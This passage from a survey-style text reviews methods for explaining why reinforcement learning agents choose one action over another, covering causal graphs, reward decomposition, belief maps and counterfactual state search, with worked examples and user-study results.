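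The COViz user studies used three agents trained with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched each agent and judged which of two behaviors its rewards favored more. Some participants saw COViz videos, some saw bar charts that split the agent's Q-values by type of reward, and some saw both. In the first study, another group saw only ordinary clips.

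| What participants saw | Correct, study 1 (115 people) | Correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Bar charts | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and bar charts | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination did significantly better than COViz or the bar charts alone, and those two did not differ significantly from each other. Everyone in the second study saw the combination last, so they could have benefited from practice. The first study avoids this problem because each person saw only one kind of explanation, and its results are nearly the same.

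It is harder to judge how much COViz achieves alone. Amitai and colleagues describe its results as better than random, but their sample question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Part of the difficulty may be that the same outcome can fit different preferences. An agent that moves its car one lane to the right might like changing lanes, or it might like the right-hand lane.

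The combination helped participants most in the second study, but 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked COViz first. Van der Waa and colleagues recorded only preferences in their pilot, so its results cannot show which of their explanations would have helped people most.

### When the alternative turns out better

Comparing outcomes can also show that the agent chose badly. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) take a complete run, forbid the agent's chosen action at each state in turn, and let the policy continue from there. They tried this on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and on LunarLander, where it lands a spacecraft.

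Clifford and colleagues first had to decide which run to explain, out of a collection gathered throughout training. An older measure scores a run by the average gap between the best and worst Q-values in its states. They multiply that gap by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. Every deviation from the run ranked highest by their measure made the outcome worse, with longer runs in Acrobot and lower rewards in LunarLander. Some deviations from the older measure's top run improved the outcome.

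Clifford and colleagues take those improvements as a sign that the older measure picked the wrong run. An engineer might find them the most useful result, because they show when the agent should have acted differently. Choosing an unusually good run before testing the alternatives also makes the agent's choices more likely to look right.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a search for alternative actions that would have improved the outcome. Its definition of these alternatives builds on work by Tsirtsis and colleagues, who look for a sequence of actions that differs from the original in at most k places and leads to a better outcome.

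### A map of causes

A simulation can show that two actions lead to different results without showing which steps connect an action to its result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, by Madumal, Miller, Sonenberg and Vetere, represents these steps in a diagram called an action influence graph. Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack an enemy base. The agent has four actions and a state of nine variables.

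Each node in the graph is a variable. An arrow labeled with an action connects two variables if the first affects the second when the agent takes that action. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect how many units the agent has, but only when it trains marines. Having more units leads to more destroyed enemy units and buildings, which lead to the reward, the last node in the graph.

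The researchers draw the arrows by hand, and the program learns how strong each effect is. While the agent trains, the program stores every step and fits an equation for each combination of action and affected variable. In a cart-pole version, the pole's turning speed would have one equation for pushing left and another for pushing right. A step where the agent pushed left would update only the first.

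To answer "why A?", the program follows the arrows from action A to the rewards. The full chain can be long, so it keeps only the first link (what the action changes immediately) and the last (what directly produces the reward). Madumal and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. They keep the last link because research on how people explain actions has found that the goal is the most important thing to mention.

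### Why not build barracks?

In the paper's worked example, the agent has just built a supply depot and a user asks why it did not build barracks. At that moment the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings.

The program compares two chains:

- **Fact:** supply depots → units → destroyed units and buildings
- **Foil:** barracks → units → destroyed units and buildings

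The program then constructs a second set of values under which building barracks would be the best choice. This set differs from the first only in having 3 supply depots instead of 1. In keeping with Lipton's difference condition, the program discards everything the two sets share, which leaves only the number of depots. A template turns this difference into a sentence explaining that it is more desirable to build a supply depot, in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings.

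The sentence omits both numbers and does not mention barracks, so it would answer "Why did you build a supply depot?" equally well. The goal of destroying more of the enemy cannot explain why the agent chose a supply depot over barracks, since barracks also contribute to that goal. An answer that used what the program found would be "I have one supply depot, and I would build barracks if I had three."

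It is also unclear how the program arrives at 3. By the paper's definition, the variables that lead into the foil action keep their current values, and the equations predict only the variables that follow from it. The number of supply depots does not follow from building barracks, so it should stay at 1, while the number of barracks should change. In the example, the number of depots changes and the number of barracks does not.

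### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues checked the causal models by using them to predict what agents would do in six tasks. From the current state, the program uses each equation to predict a new value for its variable. It then predicts that the agent will take the action attached to the equation with the largest predicted change. This assumes that a good agent chooses the action with the biggest effect.

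They fitted the equations separately with linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks. Their follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), tried a surrogate: a small decision tree trained directly on the agent's states and actions.

| Task | Linear regression | Decision trees | Neural networks | Surrogate of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
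| Cart-pole | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% | 97.4% |

The causal models correctly predicted between about 56% and 95% of actions. They did worst on BipedalWalker, where the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions that the models cannot handle accurately. Neither paper reports the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action, so it is hard to tell how impressive 95% is in a game with four actions.

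The surrogate predicted better in every task, though only slightly in LunarLander. This is expected, because it was trained on the agent's choices. The causal equations describe what actions do to the environment, so the program has to predict the agent's choice from those effects.

### The study with 120 people

For their first user study, Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people evenly among four kinds of explanation. Participants watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about its actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

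| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None, only the clips | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal, with a more detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Causal, with the standard graph | 10.90 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned little about the agent. People given the standard causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of likely effects (p = 0.034). These p-values come from the paper's table of comparisons, but the paper's text swaps them. Scores with the detailed causal explanations did not differ significantly from scores with any other kind. The averages barely changed when the researchers stopped giving credit for "I don't know".

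Participants also rated the standard causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the list of likely effects, but they did not rate their understanding of the agent significantly higher. The explanations had no significant effect on any of four measures of trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it plays badly, a good explanation ought to reduce trust, so the explanations did not necessarily fail just because trust didn't increase.

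The higher prediction scores could have come from learning about the game rather than about the agent. On average, participants rated their experience of StarCraft II at 2 out of 5. A beginner who is told that supply depots lead to more units learns how the game works, and can then predict any player who makes sensible moves. A study could separate the two effects by including an agent with an odd habit, such as building depots long after it has enough. If people still predicted that agent well, they would have learned something about the agent itself.

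### A good move or the agent's reason

Madumal and colleagues concede in the follow-up that the original explanations show what makes an action sensible, but not what led the agent to take it. The program takes the action as given, finds a path from it to a reward, and presents that reward as the goal, without ever using the policy. If an agent built a supply depot at random, the program would still give destroying more of the enemy as the reason.

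Their remedy takes the conditions for an action from the surrogate tree and keeps only those that also appear in the causal chain. It also adds a later action that the current one makes possible, so an agent might train marines because this enables an attack. The researchers had collected 240 explanations that people wrote about agents and found that people often mentioned such future actions.

They tested the new explanations on 90 people in three StarCraft II scenarios: a battle, a rescue and a building task shared with the agent. The new explanations led to significantly more correct answers than no explanation in all three scenarios (60% compared with 38% in the battle, 80% with 62% in the rescue, and 81% with 46% in the building task). The original causal explanations also led to more correct answers than no explanation in the battle, but the difference was significant in only one of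 two statistical tests. In the other two scenarios, the differences were not significant.

The new explanations did significantly better than the original causal ones only in the shared task, where participants chose their own next move to help the agent (81% to 50%). The largest improvement was therefore in cooperating with the agent rather than predicting it.

Simulated comparisons are tied more closely to the agent's policy, which determines what happens after the deviation, but they still do not reveal why the agent made the original choice. The answer to "why not right?" would be the same for the lamp-following agent as for an agent that follows the pole, because a simulated push to the right tips the pole just as far in both cases. Finding out what return the agent itself expected from the push requires looking at its value estimates, if it has any.

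### Learning the map from data

Drawing the causal graph by hand becomes impractical in large tasks, as Madumal and colleagues acknowledge. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) uses a program to find the graph's arrows. The program draws an arrow from a current variable to a future one if the two remain statistically related after accounting for the action and all the other current variables. To explain an action, it simulates that action followed by the agent's policy and highlights the causal chains that lead to rewards. The method also works for continuous actions.

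People still have to choose the variables. Yu and colleagues tested the method on a StarCraft II task in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. The game supplies hundreds of variables, which the researchers reduced to six.

The program discovered several real rules of the game, including that barracks require a supply depot and that marines come from barracks. But it found no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, even though workers bring in income by gathering minerals. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not tried building workers often enough for the connection to show up in the data.

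The missing arrow makes the graph an inaccurate model of the game, but it may help explain the agent's behavior. In this experiment, the agent learned its policy from runs simulated with the same causal model. Extra workers brought in no extra money in those runs, so the agent had little reason to build them.

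## Reading the preference from the agent's value estimates

If a Q-learning agent in the cart-pole task values a push to the left at 45 and a push to the right at 41, it pushes left because 45 is larger. This answer is more direct than any simulation can give, but it is not very useful because the gap of 4 could come from the pole's angle, the edge of the track or an error in training, and the two totals don't show which.

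In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues illustrate the problem using an agent that collects fruit on a grid where lightning can strike. The agent's Q-values show that it prefers to move right, but not which fruit it is heading for or whether the risk of lightning counted against the other directions.

### One value for each kind of reward

The people who design a task usually build its reward by adding up parts, such as points for treasure and penalties for falling off a cliff. A standard agent receives only the sum. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate, and the agent learns one Q-value for each kind of reward c. Q_c(s, a) estimates how much reward of kind c the agent will collect if it takes action a and then follows its policy. The agent still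 picks the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To compare two actions, a program subtracts their values kind by kind:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

The resulting list of differences is called a reward difference explanation. Each positive entry is an advantage of a₁, and each negative entry is a disadvantage. Suppose an agent in a grid moves right and someone asks why it did not move up.

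| Kind of reward | Value of right | Value of up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| Gold | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Step cost | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Cliff | −7 | −1 | −6 |
| Monster | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | +5 |

Five differences are easy to read, but some tasks have many more kinds of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which has a positive and a negative half. The program first adds up the disadvantages of moving right:

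d = Σ |Δ_c|, over every c with Δ_c < 0

Here d = 6 + 1 = 7. The positive half is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs this total:

MSX⁺ = the smallest set M for which Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d

The program finds it by adding advantages from the largest down. Treasure contributes 8, which already exceeds 7, so treasure alone is enough.

The negative half lists the objections that make every member of MSX⁺ necessary. To find it, the program adds up MSX⁺ without its smallest member and looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs what is left:

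v = Σ_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c − min_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c

MSX⁻ = the smallest set M for which Σ_{c∈M} (−Δ_c) > v

Treasure is the only member of MSX⁺, so v = 8 − 8 = 0. The cliff and the monster each exceed 0, and the program selects the larger, so the cliff is the critical objection. The explanation is that the agent moved right for the treasure, despite the cliff.

If treasure were worth only +6, it would no longer outweigh the 7 points of disadvantage, so MSX⁺ would consist of treasure and gold (9 points). Then v = 9 − 3 = 6. The cliff's 6 points would not exceed v, so MSX⁻ would have to include the monster as well.

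These explanations are often very short. The fruit-collecting agent has nine kinds of reward, one for lightning and the rest for the fruits at different places. When Erwig and colleagues compared its actions in pairs, one kind of reward was enough to explain the preference in the vast majority of cases. For example, when the agent preferred right to left, a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. An earlier method by Khan and colleagues had to show that the best action beat all the others at once, which can take many more reasons.

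A sufficient reason is not always a necessary one. If treasure and gold each gave an advantage of 8 against a disadvantage of 7, either would be sufficient, and the program would report only one of them. One can test whether a reason is necessary by removing it. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes doing this by multiplying each kind of reward by a weight that a user can change after training. With the weight for treasure at 0, the total difference in the table falls from +5 to −3 and the agent moves up. With the weight for gold at 0, the total difference falls to +2 and the agent still moves right.

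This test covers only the current choice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the separate values describe what to expect under the one policy the agent has learned. These values don't show how the agent would behave if it were retrained with the new weights.

### Values that assume different futures

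The separate values make sense together only if they all describe the same future. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) broke this condition in order to learn faster. In its version of Ms. Pac-Man, every pellet, fruit and ghost has its own learner, and the agent acts on their combined estimates. Each learner updates its estimate as if it could choose all later actions itself:

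Q_c(s, a) ← r_c + γ max_{a′} Q_c(s′, a′)

(The arrow here means that the estimate moves part of the way towards the value on the right.)

Juozapaitis and colleagues trained such an agent, which they call HRA, on a small grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster. In the square directly below the treasure, the agent should have moved up, but it kept trying to move right, where a wall blocked it, until the episode ended.

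The separate values show why the agent keeps pushing into the wall. Moving up collects the treasure and ends the episode, so the agent gets no gold. The treasure learner values a push into the wall as if the agent will go up next, while the gold learner values it as if the agent will go and fetch the gold. Suppose the treasure is worth 15, the best route to the gold is worth 9.5, and γ is 0.99. Moving up is then worth 15. Pushing into the wall is worth 0.99 × 15 for the treasure plus 0.99 × 9.5 for the gold, or about 24.3, which is more than any single route earns. The push leaves the agent in the same square with the same values, so it pushes right again.

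Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) corrects this by making all the learners assume the same next action. It first finds the action with the highest total, then uses that action in every update:

a⁺ = argmax_{a′} Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) ← r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

In the square below the treasure, a⁺ is up. Moving up at once is worth 15. Pushing into the wall is worth less, at 0.99 × 15 = 14.85 for the treasure and nothing for the gold.

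Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's separate values converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the grid was small enough for the researchers to calculate the true values and compare them with the networks' estimates. A neural-network version of drQ ended with almost no error, while HRA's error stayed large. A third method, drSARSA, also did well on the grid, but it learns the values of the training policy, which includes random exploratory moves. Those values can be wrong for the agent that people later question, because it no longer makes those moves.

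HRA's chart accurately shows that the agent pushed into the wall because of its value estimate for gold that does not exist. A person debugging the agent needs to see that false estimate, but the chart would mislead a person using it to predict what will happen next, because the agent will never collect the gold.

### Findings from Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues also used their charts on the spacecraft task LunarLander. Its reward includes a bonus for landing and penalties for crashing and for burning fuel. To guide learning, it also includes shaping rewards for staying upright, slowing down, approaching the pad and touching the ground with the legs.

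The drQ agent landed safely, but its choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash ought to matter most, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine rather than doing nothing consisted of speed and distance to the pad, which surprised the researchers. If the agent could still land safely after either action, the expected crash penalty would be about the same for both and would cancel out, so a short bar for crashing does not prove that the agent places little value on avoiding crashes.

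HRA never learned to land. Just before one crash, the chart showed that it preferred doing nothing because this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The charts also showed large positive values for rewards that are always negative. The researchers traced these values to Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, which produced small positive errors early in training. The learning updates then amplified the errors. In an ordinary agent, the total value would have hidden them.

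MacGlashan and colleagues extended decomposition to soft actor-critic, which can choose from a continuous range of actions. There may be no obvious second action to subtract in that setting, so they measure the influence of each kind of reward from the slope of the Q-values:

influence of i = λ ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without reward i, λ is a constant, and ∇ₐ is the slope, meaning the direction and steepness of the change as the action varies. A reward worth 100 whatever the agent does has no influence. But because the total is a sum, the difference between the two slopes is the slope of reward i. The measure therefore shows how strongly that reward pulls on the action, but not whether other rewards outweigh it.

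Over ten training runs in LunarLander, three of the shaping rewards (position, angle and speed) kept a large influence until the end of training, in line with the earlier finding. In a harder task, where a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles, the penalty for falling had far more influence early in training than the reward for moving forward. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging the robot from trying to walk. When they cut its weight to 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1, the robot made significantly more progress early on. This is better evidence than a plausible chart because they changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed as predicted.

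### Predictions built into the decision

Reward decomposition can do nothing for the standard cart-pole agent, whose only reward is 1 per step. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, split the agent's expectations by features of the future instead. People choose the features, such as whether the cart is in a safe part of the track. One part of the network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent takes an action and then follows its policy:

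Q_F(s, a) = expected value of F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …

Here Fₜ is the list of feature values t steps from now. A second part, the combining function C, turns these predictions into the Q-value that the agent uses to choose:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The agent can compute a Q-value from a state only through the predictions, so they are part of its decision. Lin and colleagues contrast this with van der Waa and colleagues' simulated consequences, which the agent does not use to form its preference.

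If C is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution to the preference is its weight times the difference between its predictions for the two actions. But C is usually a neural network, where a feature's effect can depend on the other features, so the researchers use integrated gradients to calculate the contributions. They average C's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one, and use that average as the feature's weight.

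Suppose C multiplies two predictions, and these are 3 and 2 for pushing left and 1 and 1 for pushing right. The Q-values are then 6 and 1, a difference of 5. C's sensitivity to the first prediction equals the value of the second, which averages 1.5 along the line. The first prediction differs by 2 between the actions, so it contributes 3. The sensitivity to the second prediction averages 2, and that prediction differs by 1, so it contributes 2. The contributions add up to exactly the difference in Q-values. Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property sound, and they shorten it to an MSX as before.

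Training is circular because the predictions and the policy depend on each other. In ten runs each on the cart-pole task and LunarLander, this did not measurably reduce the agents' final performance compared with ordinary DQN agents. In Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent. Prediction errors were small by the end of training in all three tasks.

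The cart-pole explanations showed that the agent had not learned the danger of the left-hand edge, presumably because it had rarely been there in training. In one state the cart was near the right-hand edge and moving right, and the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. The researchers then reversed the sign of every number in the state, which put the cart near the left-hand edge and moving left. The agent should now have pushed right, but it pushed left again, and the explanation given was the angle of the pole.

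Against an unfamiliar opponent in Tug of War, the agent lost a base in the bottom lane after buying only one building to defend it. The explanation showed that the agent had predicted a larger purchase would protect the base. But it gave more weight to the damage it predicted it would do to the enemy in the top lane, so it saved its money for an attack there. Its training opponent had never beaten it by attacking the bottom lane this way.

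Soundness guarantees that the Q-values are calculated correctly from the predictions, but not that the predictions are accurate. It also doesn't establish what information the predictions are based on, so the lamp-following agent could still give the same explanation as an agent that watches the pole.

### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra models beside it. Each of these influence predictors learns from the same experience as the agent but receives only one kind of reward, with any minus sign removed:

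U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max_{a′} U_c(s′, a′)

A high value means a source of reward c, good or bad, is close. If someone asks why a robot did not go up, a program simulates both routes and averages each predictor along each one. If the predictor for stairs is higher on the way up, a template produces a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." The word "fear" comes from the template and does not correspond to any state of the agent.

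The formula has the same form as HRA's update. Each predictor estimates value as if later actions will seek out its own reward, so the one for stairs predicts how soon a robot could reach them if it tried. This is a reasonable measure of nearby danger but not of the danger the robot will meet.

In a grid task, Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked 81 people to predict whether an agent would go up or down. They scored two predictions, which participants in the explanation groups made after seeing at least one explanation. Of those who saw the new explanations, 86% got both right, compared with 67% of those who saw average value estimates (such as 9.84 against 9.66), 63% of those who saw a map of values and 55% of those who saw no explanation. The new explanations' advantage was statistically significant only over no explanation. None of the participants who saw the new explanations described them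 as not useful, but over a third of each of the other two explanation groups described theirs that way.

The researchers also checked the predictors against the agent's choices. When they added the positive influences and subtracted the negative ones, the best-scoring action matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. A classifier trained on the same values reached 76%. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was above 0.1, and to more than 90% at higher thresholds.

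Some of the disagreement may come from the discount factors, which are listed as 0.5 for the predictors and 0.99 for the agent. A reward delayed by ten more steps keeps about 90% of its value for the agent but only 0.1% for a predictor, so distant goals that the agent was pursuing could hardly affect the predictors' estimates.

A second test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, with 15 predictors for achievements such as collecting coal. The predictors' combined values differed from the agent's own value estimates by 3.13% on average over nine runs, all with the same agent and map. The test compared the values of states, so it does not show how often the predictors would have picked the agent's action.

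Unlike embedded predictions, influence predictors do not affect the agent's decision. They resemble a surrogate with access to the agent's training, and their explanation of a choice can be sensible even if the agent made it for other reasons. Their advantage is that they work with agents that have no Q-values, such as the actor-critic agents trained with PPO in both experiments.

### Which future a value stands for

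Rewards and features summarise what follows an action, but a person may want to know which states the agent expects to reach. Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by the states expected to follow it, and ten that explain it by expected rewards.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can recover the expected states from an ordinary Q-learning agent after training. Their proof uses a small decision problem. From the starting state s₀, action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂, both without reward. One more action then ends the episode:

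| State | Reward for a₀ | Reward for a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| s₂ | 1 | 2 |

Without discounting, both actions at s₀ are worth 2. The agent can earn 2 by taking a₀ twice or a₁ twice, and we cannot tell from the value 2 which route it stands for. Yau and colleagues conclude from this that an explanation after the fact is impossible in any task with more than one optimal policy.

Their remedy is to record the expected states during training, in what they call a belief map. For each state and action, the map H(s, a) lists how often the agent should expect to visit every state-action pair afterwards, with later visits discounted. The agent updates it alongside the Q-values:

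H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1₍ₛ,ₐ₎ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1₍ₛ,ₐ₎ is a list with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. This is the Q-learning update with 1₍ₛ,ₐ₎, which records the visit, in place of the reward.

A belief map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying every expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

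Σ_{x,b} H(s, a)[x, b] · R(x, b) = Q(s, a)

In the small problem, the map for a₀ at s₀ contains one visit to (s₀, a₀), worth 0, and one to (s₁, a₀), worth 2. The map for a₁ contains (s₀, a₁) and (s₂, a₁), also worth 0 and 2. Both totals are 2, but the maps show that the first route goes through s₁ and the second through s₂.

Yau and colleagues prove that consistency holds at every step of training if H and Q both start at zero and each state-action pair has a fixed reward. The consistency condition is true at the start, and each update changes both sides in the same proportion. Neural networks start with random values, so deep agents lack this guarantee, and Yau and colleagues warn that the method could attribute the wrong intention to them.

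In the paper's blackjack example, the player's cards add up to 7 and the dealer shows a 5. The researchers trained one agent well and another poorly, on a small, fixed set of past games. They compared each agent's belief map for taking a card with a simulation of what would happen. The poorly trained agent's map showed too high a chance of eventually going over 21, which explained why it stopped taking cards too early. Simulation alone would not have explained this, because the true odds give no reason for such caution.

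A mismatch between the belief map and simulation does not always indicate a mistake. In the cart-pole task, the researchers sorted the four numbers of the state into coarse ranges, so the agent could not tell nearby positions apart. Its belief map was therefore spread over many states, even though rerunning the simulator from one exact starting position always produced the same run.

### With the whole Q-table and a simulator

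The proof applies to someone who sees a single value. A person with the whole Q-table and a simulator can learn more, even in the problem used for the proof. After a₀, the simulator gives s₁, where the table lists 2 for a₀ and 1 for a₁, so the agent will take a₀ again. After a₁, it gives s₂, where the agent will take a₁. The person then knows what follows either choice, which answers the contrastive question that Yau and colleagues describe as impossible to answer. The person still doesn't know which action the agent takes first, because that depends on how its program breaks ties.

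The theorem is therefore too broad as stated, but a narrower version holds. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and both rooms are worth 2. Two agents finish training with identical Q-tables, but in their recent updates one happened to reach mostly A and the other mostly B. Their belief maps differ, but the simulator gives each agent equal odds of reaching A or B. No one could distinguish the agents using only the Q-table and the simulator, because neither records the agents' past experience.

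That information may not affect the agent's choice, though. Agents with the same Q-table and the same tie-breaking rule will act identically whatever their belief maps contain, because they never use the maps when choosing. A belief map explains how a Q-value arose, which helps in finding faults in training, as in blackjack, but it does not describe a plan that the agent follows.

Belief maps also grow quickly. The coarse cart-pole task has 162 states and two actions, or 324 pairs, and each pair needs a list of 324 expected visits, which makes 104,976 numbers. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* that nobody has shown such methods to work in complex environments. Their own method splits the Q-value by time, so the network predicts the reward at each of the next N steps and a single remainder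 for all later rewards.

In their example, a drone can fly down past four coins worth 1 each or up to a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the coins are worth 3.52 in total and the chest 3.26. At successive time steps, the downward route yields 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, while the upward route yields nothing until the last step, when it yields 3.26. The drone prefers the coins because it starts collecting them sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, the same comparison showed one early reward for firing, a slightly later one for waiting, and no difference after that. The agent expected to fire soon in either case.

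Towers and colleagues used the data and choices of existing Atari agents to train new networks that make the split predictions, so they did not have to train agents from scratch. The new networks scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games tested, and their total Q-values were close to those of the originals. An engineer can therefore add split predictions after an agent has been trained, but the explanation then describes a close copy of the original agent.

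### Values for actions the agent rarely tries

Answering a "why not" question requires the value of an action that the agent usually avoids, so the agent has little experience from which to estimate it. In the grid with the cliffs, Juozapaitis and colleagues reduced the share of random moves to 10%. With four actions available, the agent then tries each action it does not prefer on about 2.5% of its visits to a state. More exploration would improve the estimates for these actions but cause more bad moves during training.

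*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how loosely the data can constrain these values. In the study, a second network of the same design as a DQN-type agent's learned only from that agent's experience. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the agent usually chose, but agreed less well on other actions. Averaged over 57 Atari games, the highest-valued action differed between the networks in more than 75% of states. In about 12 of the games, the second network greatly overestimated some values. The first network's values were probably better, because the agent could act on its mistaken preferences and correct them. Still, two networks can fit the same record and lead to different answers to "why not right?"

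The answer can also change during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) that a few learning updates change the preferred action in a large fraction of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how an update based on one batch of states unexpectedly alters a network's outputs for states outside the batch. If the cart-pole agent's preference of 45 to 41 reverses in a copy saved a few updates later, a detailed account of the 4-point gap explains only noise. Comparing several saved copies would show whether the preference reverses.

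An engineer can check the agent's estimate of 41 by simulating the push to the right and comparing the return with it. If the push earns 50, the estimate was wrong, but it still explains the agent's choice, just as the nonexistent gold explained HRA's.

### Agents without Q-values

A PPO agent has no Q-values to subtract. A designer could split the agent's estimate of a state's value by kind of reward or by time, but the agent does not use that estimate to choose actions. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that expectations and decisions are less closely linked in agents that learn directly from the returns they receive. Their influence measure does not work without Q-values.

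Rachum and colleagues suggest starting from the action probabilities. If the cart-pole agent pushes left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12, the preference to explain is

m = π(left | s) − π(right | s) = 0.76

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. By adapting a method from Hu and colleagues, a program could trace this preference to the experience that produced it. For each step recorded during training, the program compares two directions of change in the network's parameters: the one that would raise m and the one in which that step pushed the parameters. A positive score means that the step strengthened the preference for left, and a negative score means that it weakened it.

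The answer to "why left rather than right?" is then a list of past experiences, perhaps runs in which pushing right was followed by a fall. The scores cover only one round of training at a time, so they don't capture a step's effect on the data the agent collects later. Rachum and colleagues have not implemented their version. They also warn that a policy may assign arbitrary probabilities in states it never visits, so the training history may not explain a preference of 0.76 in such a state.

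## Finding what would have to change for the agent to choose otherwise

An agent's values explain its preference in its current state. To answer "What would have to differ for you to push right?", a program has to find a counterfactual state, an altered version of the current one in which the policy picks the foil. Hayes and Shah's program looked for such states among its records, but a program can also search states that nobody has recorded.

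### The nearest state with a different action

For a current state s and a foil b, the basic search is

minimise d(s, s′) over all states s′ with π(s′) = b

where d is a measure of distance. Researchers usually add two more requirements. The altered state should differ in few features, so that a person can take in the difference (sparsity), and it should be a state that could occur in the task (plausibility). A program can treat both as penalties added to the distance.

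The choice of d affects the answer. In the cart-pole task, the cart's position can reach 2.4 units, while the episode ends when the pole's angle reaches about 0.21 radians. In these raw numbers, tipping the pole from upright to its limit is a smaller change than moving the cart by 0.3 units. A search that used them would tend to change the pole's angle, regardless of how the policy uses the cart's position.

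*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes an exact search for tasks with discrete states. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numeric variables, plus 1 for each categorical variable that differs, such as a passenger's destination. The search checks the policy's action in every state one unit from the original, then continues outwards only from states where the action is unchanged. This finds the nearest state with a different action, because every earlier state on a shortest path to it is closer to the start and must therefore have the original action. But the search may miss the nearest state where the agent chooses a particular foil, because that state may be reachable only through states where the agent takes some third action.

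The program also returns the region it has crossed, which shows how stable the choice is. In a task where a taxi fetches and delivers a passenger, a trained agent chose to pick up the passenger when the taxi was at the passenger's stop. The region contained only three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. If the taxi was one square away or the passenger was at another stop, the agent drove instead. In a state where the taxi had to drive south, the region covered 125 of the task's 500 states. A small region can therefore mean that the choice is precise or that it is fragile, depending on the action.

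The taxi task has four possible destinations, so one of them must have changed the agent's decision about the pickup, presumably the stop where the passenger was already standing. A passenger already at the destination needs no ride, so the agent never has to act in that state. Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately include such states to probe the policy's logic.

### Close in features but out of reach

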